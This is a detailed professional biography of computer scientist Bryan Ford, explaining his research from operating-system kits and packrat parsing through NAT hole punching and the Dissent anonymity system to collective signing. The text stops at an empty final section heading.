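# Bryan Ford: A Professional Biography

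## Utah and MIT: operating systems, parsing and connections between devices

Bryan Ford is a computer scientist who leads the Decentralized and Distributed Systems (DEDIS) lab at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. A distributed system is a set of computers that do one job together over a network. It is also decentralized if independent parties run the computers and no single authority's failure or corruption can break the whole system. A bank's network of data centres on three continents is distributed but not decentralized, because the bank controls all of it. Ford worked on operating systems and programming languages before he turned to decentralized systems, and much of his early work is still in use.

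The dates below come from Ford's August 2025 CV, except for the date of his master's degree, which comes from an older CV from his years at Yale. MIT's library record of his doctoral thesis confirms its year and adviser.

| Years | Institution | Position or degree | Mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| to 1998 | University of Utah | BSc | Jay Lepreau |
| to 2008 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | MSc 2002, PhD 2008 | M. Frans Kaashoek |
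| 2008–2009 | Max Planck Institute for Software Systems | Postdoctoral researcher | Peter Druschel |
| 2009–2015 | Yale University | Assistant, then associate professor | |
| since 2015 | EPFL | Associate professor | |

### Utah: operating systems in parts

At Utah, Ford worked in Lepreau's Flux research group, mostly on kernels. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. Ford's own list of papers, *Operating Systems*, has more than a dozen entries from 1993 to 1997, all from before he had a bachelor's degree.

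The Flux OSKit, which Ford, Back and colleagues (1997) presented with co-authors at MIT and the University of California, Davis, was a set of operating system components that developers could use separately. Researchers with a new idea about scheduling or memory need a kernel to test it in, and that kernel must also start the machine, run its disks and network cards, store files and handle network protocols. These supporting functions make up most of the code but are not part of the research. Free systems such as Linux and BSD (a family of Unix systems from Berkeley) already had good versions of all these components, but each one depended on the rest of its own kernel.

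The paper distinguishes modular code from separable code. BSD was modular because its drivers and memory allocator were distinct pieces of software, but nobody could use the drivers without the allocator. The OSKit removed such dependencies in two ways. Where a kernel needs only one version of a service, the component calls a small function that the developer may replace. For instance, all the drivers request memory through one such function, which has a default version in case the developer doesn't supply one. Where several versions must coexist, the developer connects the components while the system runs. For example, a disk driver returns a handle to itself once started, and the new kernel passes that handle to the file system, which can then read the disk without any built-in reference to that driver.

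Most of the parts were other people's code, which the group left almost unchanged. They wrapped each part in a thin layer of "glue" that imitates the environment the code expects. BSD code, for example, constantly refers to the "current process", which a new research kernel may not have. The glue therefore creates a temporary process record each time the kernel calls the component and discards it when the call returns. Because the imported files stay almost unchanged, developers can apply a new Linux or BSD release as a patch. The group could also combine code from different systems. The 1997 version ran more than fifty Linux device drivers under FreeBSD's networking code and took its file systems from NetBSD, reusing more than 230,000 lines in total.

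However, the borrowed components could safely run only one thread at a time, so a machine with several processors had to put a lock around each whole component. Finer locking would have required rewriting the imported code, which the OSKit was meant to avoid. The early users seem not to have minded. More than half the code of the group's own research kernel, Fluke, came from the OSKit. Researchers at MIT used it to run the programming language Standard ML directly on the hardware, a group at Davis did the same with a parallel language called SR, and others built a small Java network computer. All of these projects were the work of co-authors or their colleagues, so the paper is stronger evidence that the method worked than that outsiders would adopt it.

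Fluke was the more ambitious idea. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, in which programs run as if they had the hardware to themselves. Virtual machines can run inside one another, so an operating system could be built from layers of them, with one layer managing processes, another moving memory to disk, and another saving the state of everything. With conventional virtual machines, this design is too slow to be practical. Each layer must catch and imitate every privileged instruction from the layer above, and in doing so it executes privileged instructions of its own, which the layer below must catch in turn, so the overhead grows exponentially with the number of layers.

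Ford, Hibler and colleagues (1996), in *Microkernels Meet Recursive Virtual Machines*, avoided this by not imitating real hardware. Fluke's small kernel offers an interface much like that of ordinary processes, and any process can create child processes inside itself and offer them the same interface. All of a child's memory and threads count as part of its parent's state, so the parent can save, move or delete the child and its descendants as a unit. The parent also controls which outside services the child can reach. Once it has passed on a connection to a service such as a file server, the child's messages go there directly, bypassing the layers in between, so a layer slows only the operations it intercepts. The group's checkpointer, a layer that saves running programs so that they can restart later, worked unchanged around one application or the entire machine.

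The measured slowdown was about 0 to 35 percent per layer (the paper's conclusion gives 0 to 30), against 20 to 100 percent in earlier work on conventional virtual machines. The slowdown depended on the program. One that mostly computed ran at almost full speed regardless of the number of layers, while a file-reading test slowed by 34 percent once the group added a layer that copied every message. These were small benchmarks on an unoptimised prototype, which took 103 milliseconds for the computing test where FreeBSD took 72, and the figures for conventional virtual machines came from a different system. The results support the claim that nesting need not make programs severely slower, but they are weak evidence of how a full desktop would have run.

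Between Utah and MIT, Ford worked at Phobos, a networking hardware startup that, according to his page *Past Work at MIT and Yale*, is now SonicWall.

### MIT: parsing in linear time

Ford's 2002 master's thesis at MIT was about parsing, the step in which a program such as a compiler works out the structure of a text. (That year he also wrote an essay on delegative democracy, an early form of his later interest in voting.) *Packrat Parsing* (Ford, 2002) starts from an old trade-off between two ways of parsing. A parser can predict which grammar rule applies by looking at the next symbol or two, which is fast but rules out many convenient grammars. Or it can try each alternative in turn, backtracking to where it started whenever one fails, which is simple and flexible but can be extremely slow.

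In a simple grammar for arithmetic, a sum is either "product, plus sign, sum" or just "product", a product is either "primary, times sign, product" or just "primary", and a primary is a digit or a sum in brackets. Given a lone digit, a backtracking parser reads a product, looks for a plus sign, finds none, then goes back and reads the same product again. Each time it reads a product, it does the same with primaries. It therefore reads the contents of a pair of brackets four times, and ten nested pairs around one digit multiply the work by 4¹⁰, about a million.

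The repetition is unnecessary because the result of applying a rule at a given position never changes. A packrat parser stores each result the first time it computes it. With four rules and a text of *n* characters, there are only 4(*n* + 1) results to store, or 88 for the bracketed digit. Ford's example is the text 2\*(3+4). Suppose the parser needs a primary at position 3, where the bracket opens. It matches the bracket, looks up "sum at position 4" in its table and finds "value 7, continues at position 7". It then matches the closing bracket and stores "value 7, continues at position 8". Filling in each entry takes a fixed number of such lookups, however much text they skip over. Since the number of entries is proportional to the length of the text, the total time is too.

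Alexander Birman and Jeffrey Ullman had worked out the theory in the 1970s, when computers lacked the memory for it. Ford computed entries only on demand, an approach that suited the programming language Haskell, and showed that the memory use, though still large, had become manageable. He ran two versions of a parser for Java on source files from a cryptography library, and they used on average 301 and 695 bytes of memory per byte of text, or about 30 to 70 megabytes for a 100-kilobyte file. A conventional parser's memory use usually depends only on how deeply the text is nested, so Ford advised against the method for large, flat, machine-generated data. He also noted that it suits languages such as C poorly, because the meaning of a word in them can depend on earlier declarations, which can make the stored results invalid.

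In 2004 he gave the approach a notation, the parsing expression grammar, or PEG. It looks like the context-free grammars that textbooks use, except that the parser tries alternatives in order and takes the first that matches. For example, if a rule *S* allows either "a" or "ab", an ordinary grammar accepts the text "ab" because the second alternative fits. A PEG that lists "a" first rejects it. *S* matches the "a", and when the parser then finds a "b" instead of the end of the text, it doesn't go back to try the second alternative, because *S* has already succeeded. A PEG that lists "ab" first accepts both "a" and "ab".

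With a PEG, a text never has two readings. In "if *p* then if *q* then *x* else *y*", an ordinary grammar can attach the "else" to either "if", so language designers have to add a separate rule. A PEG that lists the longer form first always attaches it to the inner one. However, an alternative in the wrong place can become unreachable, as "ab" did above, and the formalism provides no warning. This seems a good tradeoff for programming languages, where people want one reading anyway, but mostly not for human languages, which have real ambiguities.

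Many parser tools adopted PEGs. In Python 3.9 (2020), the developers replaced the language's old parser, which could look only one symbol ahead, with one generated from a PEG. The new parser stores results only for selected rules to save memory. Researchers have also continued to address PEGs' weaknesses. In a plain PEG, a rule that begins with itself, such as "a sum is a sum, a plus sign and a product", makes the parser loop forever. *Pika parsing* (2020) avoids this by filling the table from the end of the text backwards and from small pieces to large ones, which also makes it easier to recover from errors.

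### Connecting two machines behind NATs

Ford's other subject at MIT was the difficulty of connecting home computers directly to each other over the internet. In the internet's original design, every machine had its own public address and could contact every other. By 2005 most home machines were behind a network address translator (NAT), a device such as a home router that lets many machines share one public address. A NAT allows outgoing connections and the replies to them, but blocks other incoming traffic. This works for browsing the web, but if both ends of an internet phone call are behind NATs, each NAT blocks the other side's attempt to connect.

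"Hole punching" gets around this. Dan Kegel had publicly described it in 1999 for UDP, the internet's simple protocol for single packets, and game makers were already using it. In *Peer-to-Peer Communication Across Network Address Translators* (2005), Ford, Srisuresh and Kegel analysed it in full, extended it to TCP, the protocol for reliable streams, and measured how often it could work. In their example, machine A is behind a router with the public address 155.99.25.11, and machine B is behind one with 138.76.29.7.

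1. A and B each open an ordinary outgoing session with a server that has a public address. A's router gives A's session port number 62000, and B's router gives B's session port 31000. The server records both.
2. A sends the server a request to reach B. The server sends B's address and port to A, and A's to B.
3. A sends a packet to 138.76.29.7, port 31000. As it leaves, A's router makes a note to let in replies from there. This is the hole. If B has not yet sent anything, B's router drops the packet, which does no harm.
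4. B sends a packet to 155.99.25.11, port 62000. This opens a hole in B's router and passes through the one in A's. Traffic now flows directly in both directions, without the server.

This works only if A's router uses port 62000 again for the new session. "Symmetric" routers pick a new port for each destination, so B's packets arrive at the wrong port. TCP adds two difficulties. A program has to listen for connections and start them from the same port, which operating systems allow only through a little-known option. Some routers also reject an unexpected TCP connection instead of ignoring it, which can abort the attempt.

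To find out how common compatible routers were, the three wrote a test program and asked internet users to run it. The NAT was compatible in 310 of 380 reports for UDP (82 percent) and 184 of 286 for TCP (64 percent). Ford and colleagues stressed that the participants were volunteers, so the sample may not represent the routers in general use. The program also tested one router at a time, whereas a call usually involves two. If both must be compatible and the sample was representative, roughly 67 percent of pairs could connect over UDP and 41 percent over TCP.

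*Large-Scale Measurement of NAT Traversal for the Decentralized Web* (Trautwein, Ihle and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger sample, 4.4 million attempts from more than 85,000 networks in IPFS, a decentralized file-sharing network. In IPFS's version of hole punching, any publicly reachable participant can act as the server, and the two sides' packets are timed to leave almost simultaneously. About 70 percent of attempts succeeded, but that rate covers only cases where the preparatory steps had worked, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2005 results. TCP, which used to do worse than UDP, did as well as QUIC, a newer protocol that runs over UDP. With careful timing, 97.6 percent of the successes came on the first try. When hole punching fails, the only general remedy is still to relay the traffic through a third machine. Browser-based video calls also try hole punching first and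 use a relay if it fails.

Ford also worked on the routers' side of the problem in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. His CV lists four co-authored documents in the IETF's official series, which appear in his publication list *Networks* between 2008 and 2010. They are a survey of hole punching and related methods, two sets of requirements for how NATs should treat TCP and the internet's error messages, and a warning about networks whose private addresses overlap.

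### The Unmanaged Internet Architecture

Hole punching connects two machines that have found each other through a server. For his doctorate, Ford studied how personal devices could find each other wherever they were, when their owners had no technical knowledge and no registered internet name. In *UIA*, Ford (2008) proposed changes to three layers of the internet: how devices get names, how traffic reaches them, and how it flows once they are connected. Jacob Strauss, Chris Lesniewski-Laas, Sean Rhea, Kaashoek and Robert Morris worked with him on the first two.

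*User-Relative Names for Globally Connected Personal Devices* (2006), by Ford, Strauss and colleagues, modelled device names on the address book in a mobile phone, where names don't have to be unique worldwide. In the paper's example, Alice calls her music player "ipod" on all her own devices, and her friend Bob reaches it as "ipod.Alice". Bob's device looks up "Alice" in Bob's own list and then "ipod" in Alice's, so no registry has to assign either name.

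Such names are safe only if they point to the right device. In *Persistent Personal Names for Globally Connected Mobile Devices* (2006), Ford, Strauss and colleagues describe a system in which users "introduce" devices to each other, normally on the same local network. Each screen shows three random dictionary words, and each user must pick the other device's words from three options or choose "none of the above". If an impostor on the network is intercepting the exchange, the right words will probably not be among the options. Making people choose also stops them from clicking "OK" without looking. From then on, the name stands for a fingerprint of the device's cryptographic key, which stays the same when the device moves and can't be faked by another device.

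Two devices with the same owner can merge into a personal group. Each keeps a log of changes to the group's names, and the devices copy one another's logs whenever they are in contact, so every device has the full list and can look up names without an internet connection. Bob and Alice can meet on a bus and add contacts, and their home computers can receive the changes that evening. If Bob merges two devices that are both named "phone", that name stops working until he renames one.

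To reach a device, the software first tries the address where it last found it. If that fails, it sends a search through connections kept open among the user's devices and those of friends, favouring machines that are reliably online at a public address. A search starts with a budget of 16 tokens. Each device that receives it uses one token and divides the rest among its neighbours. If the search fails, the software doubles the budget and tries again, up to 256 tokens. The more usual method limits how many steps a search may travel, but in a social network a few very popular members would then spread even a short search to a very large number of devices.

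The group tested the search in simulation, on a map of friendships among 2,363 users of the social network Orkut. As long as at least a tenth of the devices were reliably reachable, more than 99.5 percent of searches for a direct friend's device succeeded within 256 tokens, and about 80 percent within the first 16. Searches for the devices of friends of friends succeeded almost as often. One step further out, only about half of searches succeeded, even with 40 percent of devices reachable. This is less damaging than it looks, because the design deliberately didn't try to find strangers' devices, but it means the system could not have replaced the internet's ordinary names. The group described the Orkut map as merely suggestive of how people would use the system.

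The prototype ran on Linux, Mac OS X and a Nokia tablet. Existing programs, including the Firefox browser and the Apache web server, worked over it without modification. The researchers used it to reach their own laptops, and connections stayed open during the trip home from the lab. The thesis added a replacement for TCP. A TCP connection delivers everything in one sequence, so one slow item holds up those behind it. Ford's "structured streams" can split off new streams with little overhead, and in a demonstration a browser could change the order of its downloads halfway through.

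In his thesis slides, Ford acknowledged "many rough edges". Nobody had tested the system on the nontechnical users it was for. The 2006 prototype did not yet include hole punching and sent traffic through a third device whenever a NAT blocked a direct connection. Users could not hide a name from other people, and the system kept its change records forever. MIT's project page still offers no stable release.

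The design has no registrar to settle disputes over who controls a group of devices. Suppose a thief gets into Bob's phone and uses it to expel Bob's other devices from his group, and Bob then expels the phone. The devices now hold two contradictory orders, each from a legitimate member, and cannot tell which came from the real Bob. Ford and colleagues had the group split in two and made every friend's link to "Bob" unusable until the friend renewed it, ideally by meeting Bob again. This sensibly leaves the final decision to a face-to-face meeting. A 2008 paper on accountable pseudonyms, from the same project, also began from such meetings.

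## Yale: repeatable computation and accountable anonymity

Ford joined Yale as an assistant professor in 2009 and became a tenured associate professor in 2014. His Decentralized/Distributed Systems (DeDiS) group there worked mainly on making parallel programs give the same result every time and on letting people communicate anonymously without allowing troublemakers to act unchecked.

The largest Yale grant that Ford led, according to his CV, was a $3.7 million contract from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The contract, which he shared with Joan Feigenbaum, a Yale colleague, and Vitaly Shmatikov, funded the anonymity system Dissent from December 2010 to October 2014. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $472,130 for the work on parallel programs. In 2012 it also gave Ford a CAREER award, its grant for early-career faculty, worth $450,000 over four years. The award funded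 research on the long-term risks of cloud computing, such as the risk that two supposedly independent services may fail together because both rely on the same hidden component.

### Determinator

A parallel program runs several threads, or sequences of instructions, at once, and they usually share memory. Suppose *x* is 1 and *y* is 2, and one thread runs "x = y" while another runs "y = x". If the first thread finishes before the second starts, both variables end up as 2. In the opposite order, both end up as 1. If both threads read before either writes, the values swap. The outcome depends on timing, which varies from run to run, so a timing bug can appear once in a thousand runs and disappear when a programmer tries to find it.

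Some earlier systems made threads run in an artificial order, for example by switching between them after a fixed number of instructions. The same input then gives the same result, but a small change to the input can change the order and bring a bug back. *Efficient System-Enforced Deterministic Parallelism* (2010) describes Determinator, an experimental operating system that instead changes how threads share memory. Amittai Aviram, whose doctorate Ford supervised, built it with Shu-Chun Weng, Sen Hu and Ford.

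In Determinator, each thread works on a private copy of the memory as it was when the thread started. The first thread reads *y* as 2 and sets its own *x* to 2. The second reads *x* as 1 and sets its own *y* to 1. When they finish, the parent program collects their results. For each thread, the kernel compares its memory with the starting snapshot and copies back only the bytes that changed. The values therefore swap every time. If two threads have changed the same byte, the kernel reports an error, just as it does when a program divides by zero. The kernel limits the copying by duplicating a page of memory only when a thread writes to it.

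The kernel must also keep other sources of variation away from programs. A program that needs the time must get it through its parent, which can log the answer and give the same one in a replay. Locks, the usual way to coordinate threads, are a problem because whichever thread arrives first gets the lock. Determinator can run older programs that use locks, but only by imposing an artificial order.

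The later magazine version of *Efficient System-Enforced Deterministic Parallelism* gives an example of a drawback of enforcing determinism. A programmer tells a build tool to run at most two jobs at a time. On Unix, the tool starts a third job as soon as either of the first two ends. On Determinator, the tool can't detect which ended first, since that depends on timing, so it waits for the job it started first, even if the other ended long ago and a processor is idle.

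The group compared Determinator with Linux on a 12-core PC. Programs whose threads seldom interacted ran about as fast on both. A brute-force password search ran 2.25 times faster on Determinator, which Aviram and colleagues tentatively attributed to bottlenecks in Linux. A financial program that relied on the artificial order lost about 35 percent in performance. Determinator was slow when the problem was small or when threads had to exchange results often, as in one standard method for solving systems of equations, because every exchange requires the kernel to switch between threads and compare memory. On a cluster of up to 32 emulated machines, the password search kept getting faster as machines were added, but matrix multiplication gained nothing beyond two machines.

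The prototype had no permanent disk storage and only a text console, so nobody could have used it for everyday work. The paper won the 2010 best paper award at OSDI, an operating systems conference (USENIX, 2010). The award is named after Jay Lepreau, Ford's mentor at Utah. In the same session, researchers from the University of Washington presented dOS, which added an artificial order to Linux. Existing programs could run on dOS, but their races remained and became repeatable. Determinator removed the races but was less compatible with existing programs. Its influence seems to have come mostly through its ideas. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, GPUfs, a file system for graphics processors, uses an adapted form of Determinator's method for reconciling separate copies. Ford also taught Yale's operating systems course with a cut-down version of Determinator, derived in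 part from a teaching system by Kaashoek's group at MIT. All twelve students in the first class rebuilt its core features.

Repeatable execution is also useful for security, because an auditor can rerun a computer's work from its logged inputs and see whether the outputs match. The group's work on anonymity addressed the much harder problem of holding people to account when nobody is supposed to know who sent what.

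### What an observer can learn from Tor

Tor, the most widely used anonymity network, sends a user's traffic through three volunteer relays under layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer and has only the addresses of the previous and next stops, so no single relay can link the user to the website. However, someone who can watch both ends of the route can link them without breaking any encryption, by matching bursts of data that leave the user's home with bursts of the same sizes and rhythm that reach a website moments later.

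Tor's designers knew about this attack but thought that such an observer was unrealistic and that a defence would use too many resources. In *Seeking Anonymity in an Internet Panopticon*, written after Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance, Feigenbaum and Ford (2013) argued that it was no longer safe to dismiss such an observer as unrealistic. When the user and the website are in the same country, a state that controls the internet provider can watch both ends. An attacker who sees only the website's end can interfere with the traffic by overloading relays one at a time and watching for the target's connection to slow down, which reveals a relay on its route.

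### DC-nets and the saboteur

David Chaum's "dining cryptographers" network, or DC-net, dates from the 1980s and doesn't pass messages along a route. Suppose one of Alice, Bob and Charlie wants to send a single bit, 1, without revealing which of them sent it. Each pair secretly flips a coin and records it as 0 or 1. Alice and Bob get 1, Bob and Charlie get 0, and Charlie and Alice get 1. Each person combines their two coins with XOR, which gives 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. Bob and Charlie publish their results, and Alice, the sender, publishes the opposite of hers.

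| | Two coins | XOR | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (sender) | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Charlie | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The XOR of the three published bits is 1. Each coin went into two of them, so the coins cancel and only Alice's reversal is left. If she had sent nothing, the published bits would have been 0, 1 and 1, whose XOR is 0.

Bob now knows that someone sent a 1, but not who, because he hasn't seen the coin that Alice and Charlie share. The published bits would be the same whether that coin is 1 and Alice reversed her bit, or it is 0 and Charlie reversed his. Someone who records all the traffic learns no more than Bob does, since everyone transmits the same amount in every round.

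The same property protects a saboteur. If Charlie also reverses his bit, the total is 0 and Alice's message is lost. For longer messages the members repeat the procedure bit by bit, and Charlie can corrupt the whole message by sending random bits without anyone being able to tell that he did it. Herbivore, the first practical system to use DC-nets, let members of a jammed group move to another one, but its groups had at most a few dozen members.

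### Dissent: tracing the saboteur

*Accountable Anonymous Group Messaging* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Ford, 2010) presented a protocol that lets members of a group send messages anonymously but can identify a member who disrupts the protocol. The paper's example is a group of journalists who run a publication like WikiLeaks. One of them wants to share a leaked document without the others finding out who shared it, even if some members are spies. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs was then at Yale and later worked with Ford again as a postdoctoral researcher at EPFL.

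In Dissent, each member prepares a plan for their own message. It assigns every member a random-looking string to transmit, chosen so that the XOR of all the strings is the message, and includes a fingerprint of each string. Anyone who transmits something else no longer matches the fingerprint. The members then only need a way to share the plans without revealing who wrote which:

1. Each member locks their plan in an inner and an outer set of encryption layers. Each set has one layer per member.
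2. The list of locked plans goes from member to member. Each one removes an outer layer from every plan and shuffles the list.
3. When only the inner layers are left, all members check that their own plan is still there, unaltered.
4. If everyone is satisfied, they publish the keys to the inner layers. The group can now read the plans but can't tell who wrote them.
5. If anyone objects, the members destroy their inner keys and reveal how they made the outer layers. The group can then retrace each step and find the cheat. This also shows which locked plan belonged to whom, but nobody can open the plans any more.

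If someone later transmits a wrong string, the anonymous sender uses another shuffle to make an accusation that exposes the culprit. Each member gets exactly one message per round, so a group can also use the system to vote or to give each member a single pseudonym.

The shuffle is slow because members must take turns. In tests for the April 2010 draft, with up to 44 machines, a one-megabyte message took less than a minute with 4 members, 4 minutes with 20 and 14 minutes with 40. That may be fast enough for leaking a document, but it is too slow for conversation. Corrigan-Gibbs and Ford also pointed out that expelling people is pointless if they can come back under a new name, so Dissent needs a closed group with known members.

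### Anytrust: one honest server is enough

In an ordinary DC-net, every pair of members shares coins, so the work grows with the square of the group's size. If one member disconnects mid-round, that member's coins no longer cancel and everyone has to start again. *Dissent in Numbers* (Wolinsky, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2012) dealt with both problems by adding a few servers, each run by a different organisation. David Wolinsky was a postdoctoral researcher in Ford's group, and his co-author Aaron Johnson was at the US Naval Research Laboratory.

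Users now share secret coins with each server but not with each other. In a group of 5,000 users and 32 servers, each user handles 32 secrets instead of 4,999. An attacker can unmask a user only by obtaining all 32, so the system assumes that at least one server keeps its secret, though users don't have to know which one. This assumption is called "anytrust".

When users drop out, the servers leave out the coins they shared with those users, and nobody else has to resend anything. The group tested different waiting times on a day's data from more than 500 machines on the public internet. When the servers waited for 95 percent of users to respond, plus a short margin, they left out 2.3 percent of users. When they waited for everyone, half of the rounds took about ten times as long or longer. But if the servers cut off slow users, an attacker could isolate the sender of a sensitive message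 by knocking most users offline just before it is sent. The servers therefore hold up a round if participation drops too sharply.

The group also found a more efficient way to trace saboteurs, which needs a shuffle only after an attack. The victim looks for a bit that they sent as 0 but that came out as 1, and reports its position anonymously. The servers then reveal all the coins for that position, which shows what each user sent there. Only the saboteur sent a 1, so the victim, who sent a 0 like every other honest user, stays anonymous. A saboteur who changed only 1s to 0s would leave no such evidence, so the software scrambles each message to make its bits unpredictable.

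In the largest test, 5,120 copies of the user software ran on 320 machines. When one percent of users sent a short message in each round, rounds took as little as 0.5 to 0.6 seconds in groups of 32 to 256, and more than a second in groups of over 1,000. In a simulated wireless network with 24 users, a megabyte of web pages took 45 seconds to load through Dissent, compared with 40 through Tor and 10 with no protection. These tests are good evidence that DC-nets can work for groups about a hundred times larger than before, but weaker evidence about real use, because the users were programs on a test network.

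In a group of 1,000, the shuffle for an accusation still took over an hour, so an attacker with many accounts could sacrifice them one by one and disrupt the group for a long time. The whole system also stopped if one server failed. Verdict, a 2013 successor, prevents jamming by having users prove that their transmissions are valid as they send them. The proofs require a lot of computation, so the system can run an ordinary DC-net and switch to them only when someone jams it. Even so, according to *A Survey on Anonymous Communication Systems* (2022), Verdict does not scale well.

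DC-nets also don't stop intersection attacks. Suppose a dissident posts to a blog under a pseudonym, and the government has records of who was online at the time of each post. The author must be in every record. If a group has 5,000 members and each is online at random half the time, twelve posts leave about one other suspect on average. Later versions of Dissent estimate how many plausible authors remain and delay a post if it would leave too few. A cautious user may then be unable to post at all, a tradeoff that Feigenbaum and Ford believed was fundamental.

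They described Dissent as a research prototype that might never replace Tor. The 2010 Dissent paper by Corrigan-Gibbs and Ford won the Test-of-Time Award at CCS, a leading computer security conference, in 2020. Ford took the anytrust idea to Lausanne, where his lab developed it further in PriFi, an anonymity system for office networks, and in collective signing.

### Lawful surveillance in the open

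The police use intersections too. After a Harvard student sent a bomb threat through Tor, the FBI identified the sender by checking who was using Tor on Harvard's network at the time. It caught the High Country Bandits, a pair of bank robbers, by searching phone records in a similar way. But in such searches, investigators also collect data on everyone else who happened to be nearby.

In 2014 Ford and Feigenbaum argued that surveillance could follow open procedures, with cryptography to limit what investigators learn. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, which Ford lists among his publications on privacy, is about "intersection warrants" that protect the privacy of bystanders. In principle, several key holders can each encrypt every phone number on the lists being searched in such a way that equal numbers still match. Investigators can then compare the lists without reading them, and the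 key holders decrypt only the matches.

A government can abuse such a power, for example by searching for phones that were near three protests rather than three robberies. One safeguard is to divide the keys among independent bodies, such as the police and a court, so that none of them can search alone, much as no single Dissent server can unmask a user. Another is the openness that Ford and Feigenbaum emphasize. If the procedure is public, citizens can see what kinds of search it permits and object to them, even while a particular investigation stays secret. Neither safeguard stops a bad warrant that all the key holders approve.

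Ford was not defending mass data collection. His CV also lists an open letter against mass surveillance from the same year and a *Huffington Post* article on whether lawful surveillance needs "data hoarding" at all. By 2016 the work had extended to contact chaining, in which investigators start with a suspect and use phone records to find the people the suspect has been in touch with.

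## EPFL and the DEDIS lab: dividing authority among many servers

In March 2015 the ETH Board, which governs Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, appointed Ford associate professor at EPFL. According to the board's *14 new professors at the two Federal Institutes of Technology* (2015), he had turned down offers from other institutions. The board expected him to strengthen EPFL's research in computer security.

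The insurer AXA supported the post through its research fund. The fund's *Launch of the Research Program in Information Security and Privacy* gives the amount as 1.5 million euros over 12 years, while Ford's CV lists 1.5 million Swiss francs from September 2015 to 2025. The fund reports its other Swiss commitments in euros, so this amount was most likely in euros too. The 12-year term dates from the launch and the CV is ten years newer, so the support seems to have ended early. At the launch, Ford said that there was "no necessary tradeoff between security, availability and privacy". His own work on Dissent suggests a tradeoff in at least one case, since the system sometimes had to delay a post to protect the author.

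Ford brought some of the lab's work from Yale, along with its name, which changed from DeDiS to DEDIS. He and his colleagues first posted the main paper on collective signing in the month of his appointment, and it has four authors at Yale and five at EPFL. Feigenbaum led the $1.7 million US government grant for the anonymity system PriFi.

### Strongest-link security

In *Decentralized and Distributed Systems Laboratory (DEDIS)*, a talk at EPFL, Ford (2025) described the lab's theme as spreading trust widely with "strongest-link security". Most systems have weakest-link security. Web browsers, for example, trust hundreds of certificate authorities, the organisations that confirm that a site really is google.com. Any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so an attacker needs to break into only one. Hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to impersonate popular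 websites.

In a strongest-link design, an attacker must defeat many independent parties. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into each of ten servers. If one break-in is enough, the attack succeeds 65 percent of the time. If it takes all ten, the attack succeeds one time in ten billion. Both figures are correct only if the break-ins are independent. If all ten servers run the same software, one bug may expose them all, and if they are all in one country, one court may be able to order all their operators to cooperate. A system that needs all ten servers also stops when one crashes, so the lab's designs often require only a large share of them.

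### Collective signing

Phones and computers only install updates that carry the manufacturer's digital signature. Anyone who steals the signing key, or can force the manufacturer to use it, can make a device accept any update. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed that devices also require the signatures of many independent witnesses, such as other companies and civil liberties groups. The witnesses make quick checks, for instance that no other file has the same version number, and ideally publish a log of everything they sign.

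Thousands of separate signatures would be slow to collect and check. At 64 bytes each, 8,192 of them would also take half a megabyte. The group's protocol, CoSi, merges them into one signature that usually takes less than 100 bytes. Each witness has a secret number *x* and publishes *G*ˣ, where *G* is a public value. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate *x* from *G*ˣ on today's computers. Whoever wants the signature, such as the manufacturer, acts as leader and arranges the witnesses in a tree, so that each one exchanges messages with only a few others.

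1. The leader announces a new round, and the witnesses pass the message down the tree.
2. Each witness picks a new random number *v* and calculates *G*ᵛ. The witnesses multiply these values together on the way up, so the leader receives a single product, *V*.
3. The leader puts *V* and the statement through a hash function, which turns them into an unpredictable number *c*, and sends *c* and the statement down the tree.
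4. Each witness that accepts the statement calculates *r* = *v* − *cx*. The witnesses add up these responses on the way back. The total, together with *c*, is the signature.

For example, suppose two witnesses have secret keys 3 and 5 and random numbers 4 and 9, and *c* is 6. Their responses are 4 − 18 = −14 and 9 − 30 = −21, which add up to −35. Adding *c* times the combined key, 6 × 8 = 48, gives 13, the sum of the two random numbers. A device does the same check with powers of *G*, so it never learns the secret numbers. The witnesses must first prove that they know their own secret keys. Otherwise a cheat could publish a key that cancels out someone else's and appear to sign for both.

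If some witnesses are offline, the leader proceeds without them and lists them in the signature. The device then verifies the signature without their keys and checks whether enough witnesses signed. With 8,192 witnesses, the list adds at most about a kilobyte.

Syta and colleagues tested CoSi on 32 machines, adding delays to simulate witnesses around the world. A round with 8,192 witnesses took just over 2 seconds on average and never more than 3. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The largest test had 33,825 witnesses, but rounds slowed because each machine was running more than a thousand of them. Adding CoSi to Google's software for logging web certificates took 315 lines of code and less than a week. The harder part is probably finding thousands of independent organisations willing to act as witnesses. The leader can't let just anyone join, because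 an attacker could then sign up thousands of times.

### What it would have done in the Apple–FBI dispute

In February 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write a special version of iOS to help it get into an iPhone that belonged to one of the San Bernardino attackers, and Apple refused. CITP's *Apple/FBI* records that Ford and Feigenbaum were among the computer scientists who signed a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the case. In *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, Ford (2016) worried more about what a government might do in secret.

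Suppose a government secretly forces Apple to sign an altered copy of iOS 11.2.1. If iPhones required cosigning, Apple would have to send that copy to the witnesses, who would see two different files with the same version number. Renaming it 11.2.1.1 wouldn't help much, because the witnesses would notice a signed version that almost nobody had received. Older transparency systems rely on devices checking with servers over the internet, so the FBI could defeat them by keeping the phone offline. With cosigning, the witnesses' signatures come with the file, so the phone can check them without a connection.

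Cosigning would not have blocked the actual order, which was public. Apple could have complied openly, and witnesses who only record that a release exists would have signed it. They also might not recognise a backdoor, so Apple or a rogue employee could still hide one in the release that everyone installs, though researchers might find it later. Cosigning also doesn't prevent break-ins that exploit existing bugs. The FBI dropped its demand in March 2016 after someone else got into the phone.

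Witnesses who refused to sign could block Apple's legitimate updates too. Syta and colleagues suggested letting users manually install an update with few or no cosignatures, but only on an unlocked phone. This seems a sensible compromise, and it would not have helped the FBI with a locked phone.

### A flaw in the scheme

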